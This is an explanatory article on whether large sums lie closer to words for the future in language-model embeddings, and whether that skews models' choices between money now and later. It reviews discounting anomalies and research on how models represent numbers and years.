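# Semantic proximity between money, numbers and the future in language models, and its effect on their choices

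## Choosing between money now and money later, and how embeddings place words

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. It first turns each word or number into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Semantic proximity is the closeness of two expressions' vectors. Expressions that occur in similar surroundings tend to get similar vectors, so "doctor" lies near "hospital", and a sum of money may lie near the words people use when writing about sums of that size. The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that large sums lie closer than small ones to words for delay and the future, and proposes that this closeness biases models' choices between money now and money later.

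The proposal draws on two bodies of work. Economists and psychologists have spent decades asking people to choose between less money soon and more money later, and have identified a small set of formulas and well-known oddities. Computer scientists have ways of measuring what the vectors inside a model encode.

### The value of a delayed reward

An intertemporal choice is between a smaller reward sooner (the sooner option) and a larger reward later (the later option), such as $5 today or $10 in two weeks. Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019) describe the usual procedure in *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*. The experimenter varies the sooner amount and the delay from question to question until the answers show an indifference point, the sooner amount at which a person has no clear preference. Someone who cannot decide between $7 today and $10 in two weeks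 values the delayed $10 at $7. In many studies the money is hypothetical, but in others the experimenter picks one answer at random and pays the person what they chose.

A discount function turns such answers into a curve. It gives the present value V of an amount A that arrives after a delay D, and it has one free parameter, the discount rate k, which sets how fast value falls as the delay grows. A lower k means more patience. Two functions dominate the literature:

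- exponential discounting, V = A·exp(−kD)
- hyperbolic discounting, V = A/(1 + kD)

With a k of 0.01 a day, $100 due in 30 days is worth about $74.08 now under the exponential function, 100·exp(−0.3), and slightly more, about $76.92, under the hyperbolic function, 100/1.3. The gap is much larger for $100 due in a year, which is worth about $2.60 under the exponential function and $21.51 under the hyperbolic one. Exponential discounting takes off the same fraction of the remaining value every day, whereas the hyperbolic rate of loss is k/(1 + kD), which starts at 1% a day and falls to about 0.2% a day after a year.

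*Exponential discounting anomalies*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, describes an experiment by Green and colleagues (1994) with choices such as $20 now or $50 in three months. Pushing both dates back by the same amount led people to switch from the sooner option to the later one. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.017 a day does the same. The $50 in 90 days is worth $19.76 to her today, so she takes the $20. With a week added to both dates, the values become $17.87 for the $20 and $18.88 for the $50, so she prefers to wait. An exponential discounter cannot make this switch, because an extra week reduces both values by the same fraction.

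Older evidence points in the same direction. In 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later in place of $15 today. *Exponential discounting anomalies* gives the median answers: $30 after three months, $60 after one year and $100 after three years. Solving the exponential formula for k gives yearly rates of 277%, 139% and 63%, whereas an exponential discounter would have the same rate at all three delays. The hyperbolic formula fits better, though not perfectly. Its k falls by about half over the same range, while the exponential k falls by more than three quarters.

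People's hyperbolic discount curve may come partly from the difficulty of the calculations rather than from impatience. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found nearly the same curve in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay, and the curve grew more pronounced when they made the problems more complex. The shape of a discount curve is therefore weak evidence about the process behind it, in a person or in a model.

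### Four framing effects

Both functions imply strict rules for how certain changes affect a choice. Multiplying both amounts by ten should leave the ranking of the two options the same, and turning both gains into payments should reverse it. Adding a payment of zero should have no effect, since zero discounted is still zero. People violate all three rules. They also violate a fourth, which nobody had thought to state, that it should not matter whether an amount is a round number.

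The magnitude effect is people's tendency to discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* (Anvari, Verdeș and Marchiori, 2022) gives the example of someone who would rather have £15 now than £30 in three months, but would wait three months for £3,000 rather than take £1,500 now. Waiting doubles the money in both cases, but under hyperbolic discounting the small choice implies a discount rate k above 0.011 a day and the large choice a k below it, so no single rate fits both choices. According to the paper, researchers have replicated the effect with several methods of questioning, with hypothetical and real stakes, and in groups ranging from American students to representative samples of Danish adults.

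The share of people who show the magnitude effect depends on the test. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) gave 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical choices, with amounts scaled to local incomes. Americans, for example, chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Only 13.8% of participants showed the magnitude effect, defined here as choosing the sooner option when the amounts were small and the later option when they were large. This test misses people whose discount rate falls as the stakes rise, but not by enough to change their choice. The effect also appears only when the amounts differ enough. Another experiment, with rewards between $2 and $33, found no difference in discounting between its smaller and larger sums.

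People discount losses less than gains, which is called the sign effect. Suppose someone would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year. If she discounted losses at the same rate as gains, she would also rather pay $550 in a year than $500 now. Many people choose to pay the $500 now. Ruggeri and colleagues found this combination of choices in 40.1% of their participants, and in 49 of the 61 countries it was the most common of the anomalies they tested.

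In the hidden-zero effect, people choose to wait for a larger payment more often when the question states the $0 that each option implies. An ordinary question offers $4.30 today or $7.50 in 22 days. The explicit version describes the same payments as "$4.30 today and $0 in 22 days" or "$0 today and $7.50 in 22 days". *The hidden zero effect* (Magen, Dweck and Gross, 2008) first reported the finding. *The Hidden-Zero Effect*, a summary by Gross, Magen and Dweck for the Russell Sage Foundation, describes two online samples. Participants in one chose between hypothetical sums, while those in the other knew that one of their choices would set their pay.

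The effect has been replicated, but at a smaller size. *The Beauty of the Zero*, by Dang, Liu and colleagues, reports a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, pooled over three studies with 2,440 people, compared with 0.84 originally. *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* reports that adding "and $0 later" to the sooner option makes people more patient, while adding "$0 today" to the later option has no effect. This is useful for a theory about words because it traces the effect to one short phrase in one of the two options.

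The decimal effect is the finding that people are less patient when choosing between round amounts of money than between non-round ones. In *The Decimal Effect*, Fassbender, Houde and colleagues (2014) gave participants matched pairs of choices. For example, one choice was between $11.00 today and $21.00 in six weeks, and its match was between $10.87 today and $20.74 in six weeks. A hyperbolic discounter should treat the two alike, since the break-even discount rate k is about 0.0216 a day in both, yet 22 of the 26 participants discounted more steeply when the amounts were round. In a later online experiment with 183 people, Fassbender and colleagues made only one of the two amounts round. Rounding the immediate amount increased impatience. Rounding the delayed amount made no measurable difference, though they caution that the experiment may have been too small to detect one. They attribute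 the effect to emotion, because people reported warmer feelings about winning round sums than about winning slightly larger non-round ones, and they argue that these feelings affect choices most when the money is available at once.

Small changes in wording do not always affect people's choices. In *A One-Sentence Nudge Against Present Focus*, Aliaev and Kiss (2025) asked 210 Hungarian students to choose between money immediately and more money in two weeks, and told about half of them to think carefully about the possibilities that money would give them. Those students were slightly more willing to wait, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

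### How words become vectors

Linguists have long observed that the words that appear near a word indicate a good deal about its meaning. Suppose we count how often "pension", "mortgage" and "snack" occur near "years", "bank" and "lunch" in a small collection of texts. The (invented) counts are 8, 6 and 0 for "pension", 6, 8 and 0 for "mortgage", and 1, 0 and 7 for "snack". These counts give each word a vector of three numbers. The vectors for "pension" and "mortgage" point in almost the same direction, while the vector for "snack" points in a different one.

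An embedding is a vector of this sort that a model uses to represent a word, a number or a text. Modern models learn their embeddings instead of building them from counts, and each vector has hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training starts with random vectors. The model predicts a missing or following word, and its vectors are adjusted slightly to reduce the error between the prediction and the real text. "Loan" and "mortgage" precede many of the same words ("over thirty years", "at a fixed rate"), so their vectors receive many of the same adjustments and move closer together.

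The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For "pension" and "mortgage", the top of the fraction is 8·6 + 6·8 + 0·0 = 96 and both lengths are 10, so the similarity is 0.96. For "pension" and "snack" it is about 0.11. Because the formula divides by the lengths, a word does not gain similarity merely by being common. For example, doubling all the counts for "snack" would not change its similarity to "pension".

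The measure captures shared use, which is looser than shared meaning. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but they tend to have similar vectors because they fit into nearly the same sentences. "Now" and "later" present the same problem. If a large sum is close to "later", it could be just as close to "now", and the closeness would then reflect talk about time in general rather than delay.

Cosine similarity also treats every direction in the space alike, but a model may store a property in only one of them. Researchers look for such a property with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict it from the vectors. For the size of a number, they would collect the vectors h that a language model produces for many numbers, then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes as close as possible to the true size (or its logarithm). They would then test whether the formula also works on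 numbers that were not in the training data.

Cosine similarity and probes can disagree. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are nearly identical by cosine similarity, at 0.98, yet a probe that uses the second entry can always distinguish them. A successful probe shows that a linear formula can extract the information from the vector. It doesn't show that the language model uses that information, since a vector can contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the output.

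### Input embeddings, hidden states and embedding models

Papers use the word "embedding" for several different objects, and much of the argument over money and the future depends on which one researchers measured.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input embeddings form a fixed table with one vector per token, so "bank" starts out with the same vector in "river bank" and in "bank loan". Many models split a sum of money such as $5,500 into several tokens, so no single vector in the table represents the amount.

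The vectors from the table pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer mixes in information from other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In most chat models, it depends on all the text up to that point, so the 500 in "receive $500" and the 500 in "pay $500" start with the same input embedding but end up with different hidden states. The model computes its answer from the hidden states, so an amount can affect the choice only through them.

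An embedding model is separate from a chat model and takes no part when the chat model chooses between $500 now and $550 in a year. It converts a whole text, whether one word or a page, into a single vector. Search systems compare these vectors to find documents that match a query, and developers train embedding models for this use, typically by moving the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. Embedding models and chat models may have learned similar associations from similar text, which is a reasonable guess but still needs to be checked in the chat model's hidden states.

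### The hypothesis as a chain of three links

With these terms in place, the claim that semantic proximity makes models patient about large sums breaks down into three:

1. Amounts differ in their closeness to the future. In some embedding space, large sums have a higher cosine similarity than small sums to words for delay and the future.
2. The model that chooses has this geometry. The same pattern exists in its own hidden states while it reads the two options.
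3. The geometry alters the choice. If someone changed how close the amount lies to the future and left everything else alone, the model would choose differently.

Each link can hold even if the next one fails. Vectors from an embedding model provide direct evidence about only the first link. Hidden states provide evidence about the second. Testing the third requires an intervention inside the model, because a correlation between geometry and choices has an obvious alternative explanation. People write about large sums in connection with mortgages, pensions and long-term plans, and they are also more patient when large sums are at stake. A model trained on their writing could learn these two patterns separately, and its vectors and choices would then correlate without either affecting the other.

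The third link also has a gap. In a choice between $5,000 now and $5,500 in a year, both sums are large and should lie close to words for the future. The link still needs an explanation of why that closeness would favour the later option rather than make both options equally more appealing.

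## How language models represent the size of a number

A language model can represent large sums as systematically closer to the future than small ones only if its vectors reflect how large a sum is. The model receives "$5,000" as a few tokens that give little direct indication of size, so it has to learn from other text that they stand for ten times as much as "$500".

### How a model splits an amount

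Model families split numbers into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models and early versions of Meta's Llama use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B (8B means eight billion adjustable weights) groups digits in threes from the left. Without a comma, 5000 becomes "500" and "0", and 50000 becomes "500" and "00", so both begin with the same token as 500. A comma splits the digits at the thousands, so "5,000" becomes "5", the comma and "000".

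A change of format, such as adding a comma, therefore changes the vectors that the model starts from. The effect on performance can be mild. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), some models did arithmetic at least as well with correctly placed commas as without them.

The table of input embeddings has no built-in order either. Each number token is a separate entry, and *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nothing in the design puts 10 near 11. Any order has to come from training text, in which round numbers, common dates and small integers dominate. Training does produce some order. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that older word embeddings already encoded the size of numbers up to 1,000 accurately.

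### Quantities and strings

The same digits can be a quantity, as in "911 dollars", or a string of characters used as a label, as in "call 911". Changing 911 to 912 barely alters the amount of money but makes the phone number wrong. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues tested how models treat digits when the text doesn't show which is meant. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the ratings, a million per model, with two measures of distance.

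Edit distance treats numbers as strings and counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Turning 200 into 100 takes one substitution, so the distance is 1. Turning 999 into 1000 takes three substitutions and an insertion, so the distance is 4, although the numbers differ by only one.

The other measure treats them as quantities on a logarithmic scale:

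d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

The distance formula simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, apart from a tiny constant that lets it handle zero. The distance is 0.5 both from 100 to 200 and from 400 to 800.

Together, the two measures explained an average of 73% of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.73). Logarithmic distance alone explained 61%, and edit distance alone 21%. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced logarithmic distance with the plain difference between the numbers, the combined figure fell to 57%. The ratings therefore followed ratios better than differences, but they also depended on how similar the numbers were as strings of digits.

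Context changed how much spelling and numerical size each affected the ratings, but both still mattered. The researchers wrote the numbers inside int() or str(), which programmers use to mark something as an integer or a string. With int(), edit distance alone explained 0.16 of the variation and logarithmic distance 0.65. With str(), edit distance explained 0.31 and logarithmic distance 0.41. Spelling also mattered more when the notation was unfamiliar. When Llama 3.1 70B rated numbers written in base 4, the fit of logarithmic distance fell from 0.78 to 0.34, while that of edit distance rose from 0.11 to 0.37. A dollar sign presumably works somewhat like int(), but the experiments did not include one.

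They found a similar mixture inside Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a linear probe to predict logarithmic distance from the model's hidden states, and its outputs correlated at 0.92 with that distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because the two distances correlate with each other at 0.27. The probe for edit distance separated the two distances less well. Its outputs correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and at 0.53 with logarithmic distance.

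Mixing numerical size with digit similarity can also affect a model's decisions. In one scenario, a model must choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, is closer to the target concentration of a compound, 785. The second is much closer in quantity, but the first shares more digits with the target. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such three-digit problems and 47% of five-digit ones. The error rates were 11% and 19% for Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.02% and 0.4% for GPT-4o.

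GPT-4o's results are evidence against the idea that a model's similarity ratings predict its choices. Edit distance explained far more of GPT-4o's similarity ratings than of Llama 3.1 70B's (0.36 against 0.11), yet GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube. A model can rate numbers partly by their spelling and still ignore the spelling when a task requires the quantity. Marjieh and colleagues tested models from 2024 and none that reason at length before answering, so the error rates may not apply to current systems.

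### A logarithmic scale for size

On a logarithmic scale, the distance between two numbers depends on their ratio. The step from $15 to $30 is as long as the step from $1,500 to $3,000 because each is a doubling, whereas on an ordinary scale the second step would be a hundred times longer. Researchers call this logarithmic compression because it squeezes large numbers together.

Papers on hidden states appear to disagree about whether models use a logarithmic scale or an evenly spaced one, but part of the disagreement comes from the word "linear". Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits and trained linear probes that predicted log₂ of each number from the hidden states. The encoding is linear in the sense that the logarithm increases steadily along one direction, so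 each doubling moves the hidden state by about the same amount. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), which uses tests from the psychology of perception, treats this finding as a rival to logarithmic compression and reconciles the two by noting that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. This reconciliation is unnecessary because the probes already predicted logarithms.

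The probes recovered the size of numbers only roughly. Fewer than half of their estimates came within 1% of the true number, and more flexible nonlinear probes did no better.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether Mistral 7B uses the information that the probes read. They took the direction that the probe had learned for the answer and added it to the hidden states in six middle layers. The model then gave a larger answer 73% of the time, though the test was lenient because any larger answer counted as a success. They also used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with a hidden state from another. In this case, the other run had 9999 as its first number. Patching the number's own tokens in the early layers changed the answer substantially. Patching the ordinary words around the number had almost no effect, even though a probe could read its value at the words that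 followed it, so the model used this information in only some of the places where it was present.

A probe trained to predict a number's logarithm may find a logarithmic scale partly because of that training target. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, without using the numbers' values. The paper measures the distances along that direction between numbers near successive powers of ten. The ratio of each distance to the one before, β, is 1 on a logarithmic scale and 10 on an evenly spaced one. Across six models, β ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, so the spacing was close to logarithmic or even more compressed.

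In five of the six models, the order of the numbers along the main direction closely matched their true order, with rank correlations above 0.9. In Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was only 0.41, so its main direction barely ordered the numbers by size. AlQuabeh and colleagues also tried a method that looks for the direction that best predicts the numbers themselves. This raised the correlation in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.93, but β rose above 1 in all six models and reached about 15 in Mistral 7B. They argue that this method stretches the spacing between numbers to fit the values it is meant to predict.

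The length of a number could also produce compression. Each extra digit means a tenfold increase, so the number of digits is a crude logarithm. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random strings of letters of matching lengths. In Pythia 2.8B, the letters gave almost the same β as the numbers (0.53 and 0.54) and were nearly as well ordered, though their main direction explained only about half as much of the variation. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that, in the first layer of Llama 2 7B, their probe gave nearly the same estimate for all numbers of a given length. By the tenth layer, its estimates were close to the true values. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, since Marjieh and colleagues found a logarithmic pattern among numbers below 1,000, which they describe as single tokens in all their models.

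More recent work gives the logarithmic reading qualified support. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes to predict the log₂ of numbers in seven open models. In Mistral 7B, the typical error was 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. They suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may occupy different directions. If so, a probe for plain numbers might fail on sums of money, but they did not test units.

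Errors of this size matter in a choice between similar sums. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the probe's estimates identified the larger one no better than guessing. The sums in "$500 now or $550 in a year" differ by 10%. Another probe, which read the hidden state after both numbers, identified the larger one in over 90% of all pairs, although it also did worse on close ones. Yet when Yuchi and colleagues asked the models directly to compare numbers in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, only 50–70% of their answers were correct, so the answers often did not reflect the comparison in the hidden states.

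### A circle for each digit

A rough logarithmic representation of size cannot explain how models get exact sums right. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the errors models make. When Llama 3 8B adds several numbers and the correct answer is 833, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. A noisy representation of size would produce answers close to 833, but these errors change a single digit, even when that makes the answer wrong by 200.

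They proposed that the model stores each digit separately as a point on a circle. A digit t sits at

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so the ten digits are evenly spaced and 9 is next to 0. Using one probe per digit, they recovered every digit of held-out numbers up to 2,000 about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The same kind of probe recovered the whole number as a single value less than 1% of the time. The two models divide numbers into tokens differently, so tokenisation alone does not explain the result.

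Levy and Geva then edited the digits inside Llama 3 8B as it solved problems such as "375 + 0 =". They moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to that digit or subtract 5 from it. Moving the tens digit of 375, for example, should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in 47–50%. A comparable edit along a linear direction for the number's value produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit code clearly affects the output, but most edits did not produce the exact number intended. Levy and Geva accept that the model may hold other representations of the same number, or that some information may have been passed on before their edit.

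Input embeddings also contain periodic patterns. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe built from sine and cosine waves to identify the numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly in most of the models they tested. Linear and logarithmic probes did worse. One model, OLMo 2 32B, lacked the wave pattern but still made very few arithmetic errors, so the pattern is not necessary for accurate arithmetic.

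### How the representations fit together

These findings are compatible because a hidden state can hold more than one representation of a number. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 entries. A hypothetical model could represent 375 with just seven, using one for log₂ 375 (about 8.55) and two for each digit's position on its circle. A linear probe could read the size from the first entry, and circular probes could read the digits from the other six. PCA on numbers of very different sizes might pick out the first entry, since it would vary most. The representations of 375 and 325 would also reflect their similarity as strings, because the numbers share two of their three digits.

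Real models separate some properties of numbers in this way. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) examined the numbers 1 to 9 in Qwen2.5-Math and found an angle of 88.8 degrees between the direction for size and the direction separating odd from even. This is almost a right angle, so a change in one barely affects the other. The model also represented the same number along largely different directions in different tasks, such as counting and addition, though the relations between numbers stayed similar. Both results concern single digits, so they make the seven-entry picture plausible for sums of money but don't confirm it.

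A pattern may be visible in a model's number embeddings and still be of little use to the model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared a transformer, the design behind current chat models, with an LSTM, an older kind of network. The LSTM's number embeddings had a stronger wave pattern with a period of ten than the transformer's, yet numbers with different last digits were much harder to separate because other variation in the embeddings obscured the pattern.

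Of these representations, the circles are the least promising basis for a link between large sums and the future. Going round a circle from 0 to 9 leads back to 0, so no direction on it consistently means "more". Larger numbers do lie further along the logarithmic direction. Cruder features of the text, such as the number of digits or the presence of a comma, also indicate a larger number.

### Number size in embedding models

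Embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, also preserve information about numbers, along with much else. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, a two-page conference abstract, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) embedded numbers with models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, then used a linear model to recover the values. For positive decimals between 0 and 1, R² was at least 0.95 for every provider.

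But size was a small part of what the vectors contained. If an embedding model represented only a number's value, one direction would explain all the variation between the vectors. Davies and colleagues report that the main direction explained less than 40%, and as little as 2% in some settings, although their detailed results include one exception of 44%, for a Voyage model on positive and negative integers. Values were harder to recover from the vectors when the researchers added decimal places or mixed positive and negative numbers. The loss was small for positive decimals, but R² fell as low as 0.48 in Google's model for integers of both signs.

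The first link in the hypothesis rests on cosine similarity, which gives equal weight to every direction in the representation. The similarity between "$5,000" and "later" may therefore depend more on the digits, the format or the dollar sign than on the size of the sum. Prices with cents, such as $10.87, add another source of variation.

### Ratios in ordinary text

A model can space numbers logarithmically without perceiving quantity. Rinaldi and Marelli (2019), in *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law*, found traces of this spacing in word embeddings built from 2.8 billion words of English. Under Weber's law, the smallest change that people notice in a stimulus is a fixed fraction of its size (ΔI/I = K), so someone who can just distinguish 10 dots from 12 should need about 120 dots to notice a difference from 100.

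Rinaldi and Marelli took the vectors for the words "two" to "twenty" and measured the distance between each pair as 1 minus their cosine similarity. Numbers further apart in value had vectors further apart, with a correlation of 0.76. The vectors reflect the fact that "four" and "six" are better substitutes for "five" than "two" is in a sentence like "there are five birds on the tree". The distances, together with a measure of how much each vector's entries varied, predicted the ratio between two numbers with an R² of 0.80, so the difference between how people write about two and four resembles the difference between how they write about four and eight. The pattern held in nine languages, including Esperanto, and was much weaker for months and days of the week, which have an order but no size.

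They take this as a sign that an ancient, approximate sense of number shapes human speech. Word frequency is another possible explanation, since small number words are much more common than large ones. Frequency alone predicted the ratios almost as well, with an R² of 0.77. Adding the vector measures raised it to 0.85, so the vectors contain some information beyond frequency, but not much. Under either explanation, a model could learn ratio-based spacing from text alone. However, the evidence covers small number words, and sums such as $5,000 may follow different patterns.

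### Why compression alone does not produce patience

Logarithmic spacing resembles human number sense, so it is tempting to treat it as an explanation of the magnitude effect, people's tendency to discount large rewards less steeply. By itself it predicts no such effect. Taking logarithms of the hyperbolic discount function gives

log V = log A − log(1 + kD)

On this scale, a given delay subtracts the same distance from every amount. A chooser who follows the formula waits for the later option when the two amounts are more than log(1 + kD) apart. The distance between $5,000 now and $5,500 in a year is log 1.1, the same as between $50 now and $55 in a year. A model that compared amounts only by their distance on a logarithmic scale would therefore discount small and large sums equally.

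A magnitude effect also requires the choice to depend on where the amounts lie on the scale. Closeness to the future could create this dependence. If closeness rose steadily along the logarithmic direction, doubling $15 to $30 would increase it as much as doubling $1,500 to $3,000, so a test would need amounts that differ by large ratios to detect the change.

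## How language models represent years, delays and the future

A sum of money can lie close to the future in a language model only if something in the model's vectors represents the future. English can refer to the future with a calendar date ("in 2031"), a delay ("in five years") or a word that specifies no length of time, such as "later" or "eventually". These are not interchangeable, because "in five years" means 2031 only to a reader who knows that it is 2026, and "eventually" does not correspond to any number of years.

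A typical intertemporal choice includes a delay, and the hypothesis concerns words for delay and the future. Most research on how models order time uses calendar years instead. Years are the clearest example of numbers that refer to times. The digits give an amount in "$2,031" and a date in "in 2031", so researchers can present the same digits both ways and see what changes.

### Why years form a curve

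In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark found that a linear probe could recover the dates of historical events from a language model's hidden states. Models therefore represented calendar dates in order, at least those in the past.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this order to word counts in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They measure the association between two words, roughly, as

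log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the words occur near each other and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. For years, they assume that the association depends only on the gap between them and shrinks exponentially as the gap grows, in proportion to exp(−gap/σ). If σ were 50 years (an invented value), a gap of ten years would give 0.82 and a gap of a century 0.14, whether the earlier year was 1750 or 1850.

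They prove that embeddings learned from such counts vary as waves along their main directions. The slowest wave mostly rises from the earliest years to the latest, and the next separates the middle years from both ends. Together, these two waves bend the line of years into an open curve, and faster waves add detail. A linear probe can combine the waves to estimate the year, which would explain the earlier finding.

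The years from 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curve, though not perfectly, both in word embeddings built from Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 2B. A year's vector also reflects its events and the digits used to write it. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars, which a great many articles discuss. Gemma splits numbers into single-digit tokens, and its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another.

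Two expressions can also become close without appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two different months from the Wikipedia counts, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also indicate the season. A sum of money could likewise end up near "later" if both often appear with "mortgage", even if they rarely appear together.

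Much of this work does not include future years. Karkada and colleagues study years only up to 2020. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test, in five languages, of whether models represent years along a straight line, but it covers years only up to 2024.

### Ratings of similarity between years

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 chat models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, a range that includes 500 years of the future. They then repeated the test with the word "number" in place of "year". Marjieh and colleagues had earlier collected the same kind of ratings for numbers.

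They compared the ratings with logarithmic distance, edit distance and a new measure, which assumes that a model judges years by how far they are from a reference year R:

d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

This version applies when both years are on the same side of R. When they are on opposite sides, the formula adds the two logarithms. With R set to 2025, the distance between 2035 and 2045 is 0.69, while that between 2425 and 2435 is 0.02. The formula squeezes together years far from the present, in both the past and the future. It works badly close to R, where it puts 2024 and 2026 at a distance of zero and so can't represent the difference between last year and next year.

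The table gives the share of variation in the ratings (R²) that each distance explained. It leaves out Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, whose ratings of years had no relation to any of the three distances.

| Model | Years: logarithmic | Years: edit | Years: reference | Numbers: logarithmic | Numbers: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
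| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

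The reference distance fitted best in six of the 12 models, which Li and colleagues describe as most of them. In one of the six, Qwen2.5 3B, it explained 4% of the variation. The fit was best in Qwen2.5 14B, and the much larger 72B model had half its R², although Li and colleagues argue that the pattern emerges as models grow.

The comparison with plain numbers is better evidence that models treat years differently. Logarithmic distance fitted best in nine models when the prompt used the word "number", but in only two when it used "year". This was mainly because logarithmic distance fitted years worse than numbers. The R² of the reference distance rose in only three models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemini 2.0 Flash). In GPT-4o, the reference distance fitted best even for plain numbers, so either that model treats four-digit numbers as years regardless of the label or the measure reflects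 something other than time.

Li and colleagues assumed a reference year of 2025, fixing it in advance because they thought a fitted value would mix time with other influences. Separately, they moved a five-year window along the ratings to find where neighbouring years seemed least alike, which should be where a model distinguishes years most finely. They found a fairly clear point in five models: 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5 14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. They caution that other factors also affect these estimates. The results support a reference point in the recent past, but not a shared one at 2025.

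All of these ratings concern calendar years. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Li and colleagues explain that they used only years because dates and clock times repeat in cycles. They did not test delays, and a model that compresses the gap between 2425 and 2435 does not necessarily compress the gap between "in 400 years" and "in 410 years".

### Neurons and layers

Li and colleagues next searched the ten open models for neurons that respond to years. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs. They gave each model the same numbers labelled "Year" or "Number", and kept the neurons whose activation was much higher for "Year" and was higher for over 95% of the numbers. Between 0.67% and 1.71% of neurons met both criteria, mostly in the middle and late layers.

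In several models, the average activation of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest around a particular year and rose for years before and after it, steeply at first and then more slowly. This pattern was clearest in the larger models. Li and colleagues fitted activation to the logarithm of the distance from 2025, separately for past and future years. The highest R² they report is 0.756, for past years in layer 71 of Qwen2.5 72B. This is the best-fitting layer, so the figure overstates how well the formula describes the model as a whole.

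Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the three distances from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model gave its rating. In the Qwen models, the probes predicted logarithmic distance best in the early layers and the reference distance best in the late ones, where their predictions of logarithmic distance were much less accurate. In the two larger Llama models, the reference distance was harder to predict at first, but by the last layers the probes predicted both about equally well. They interpret this as a shift from representing the size of the number to representing time more abstractly.

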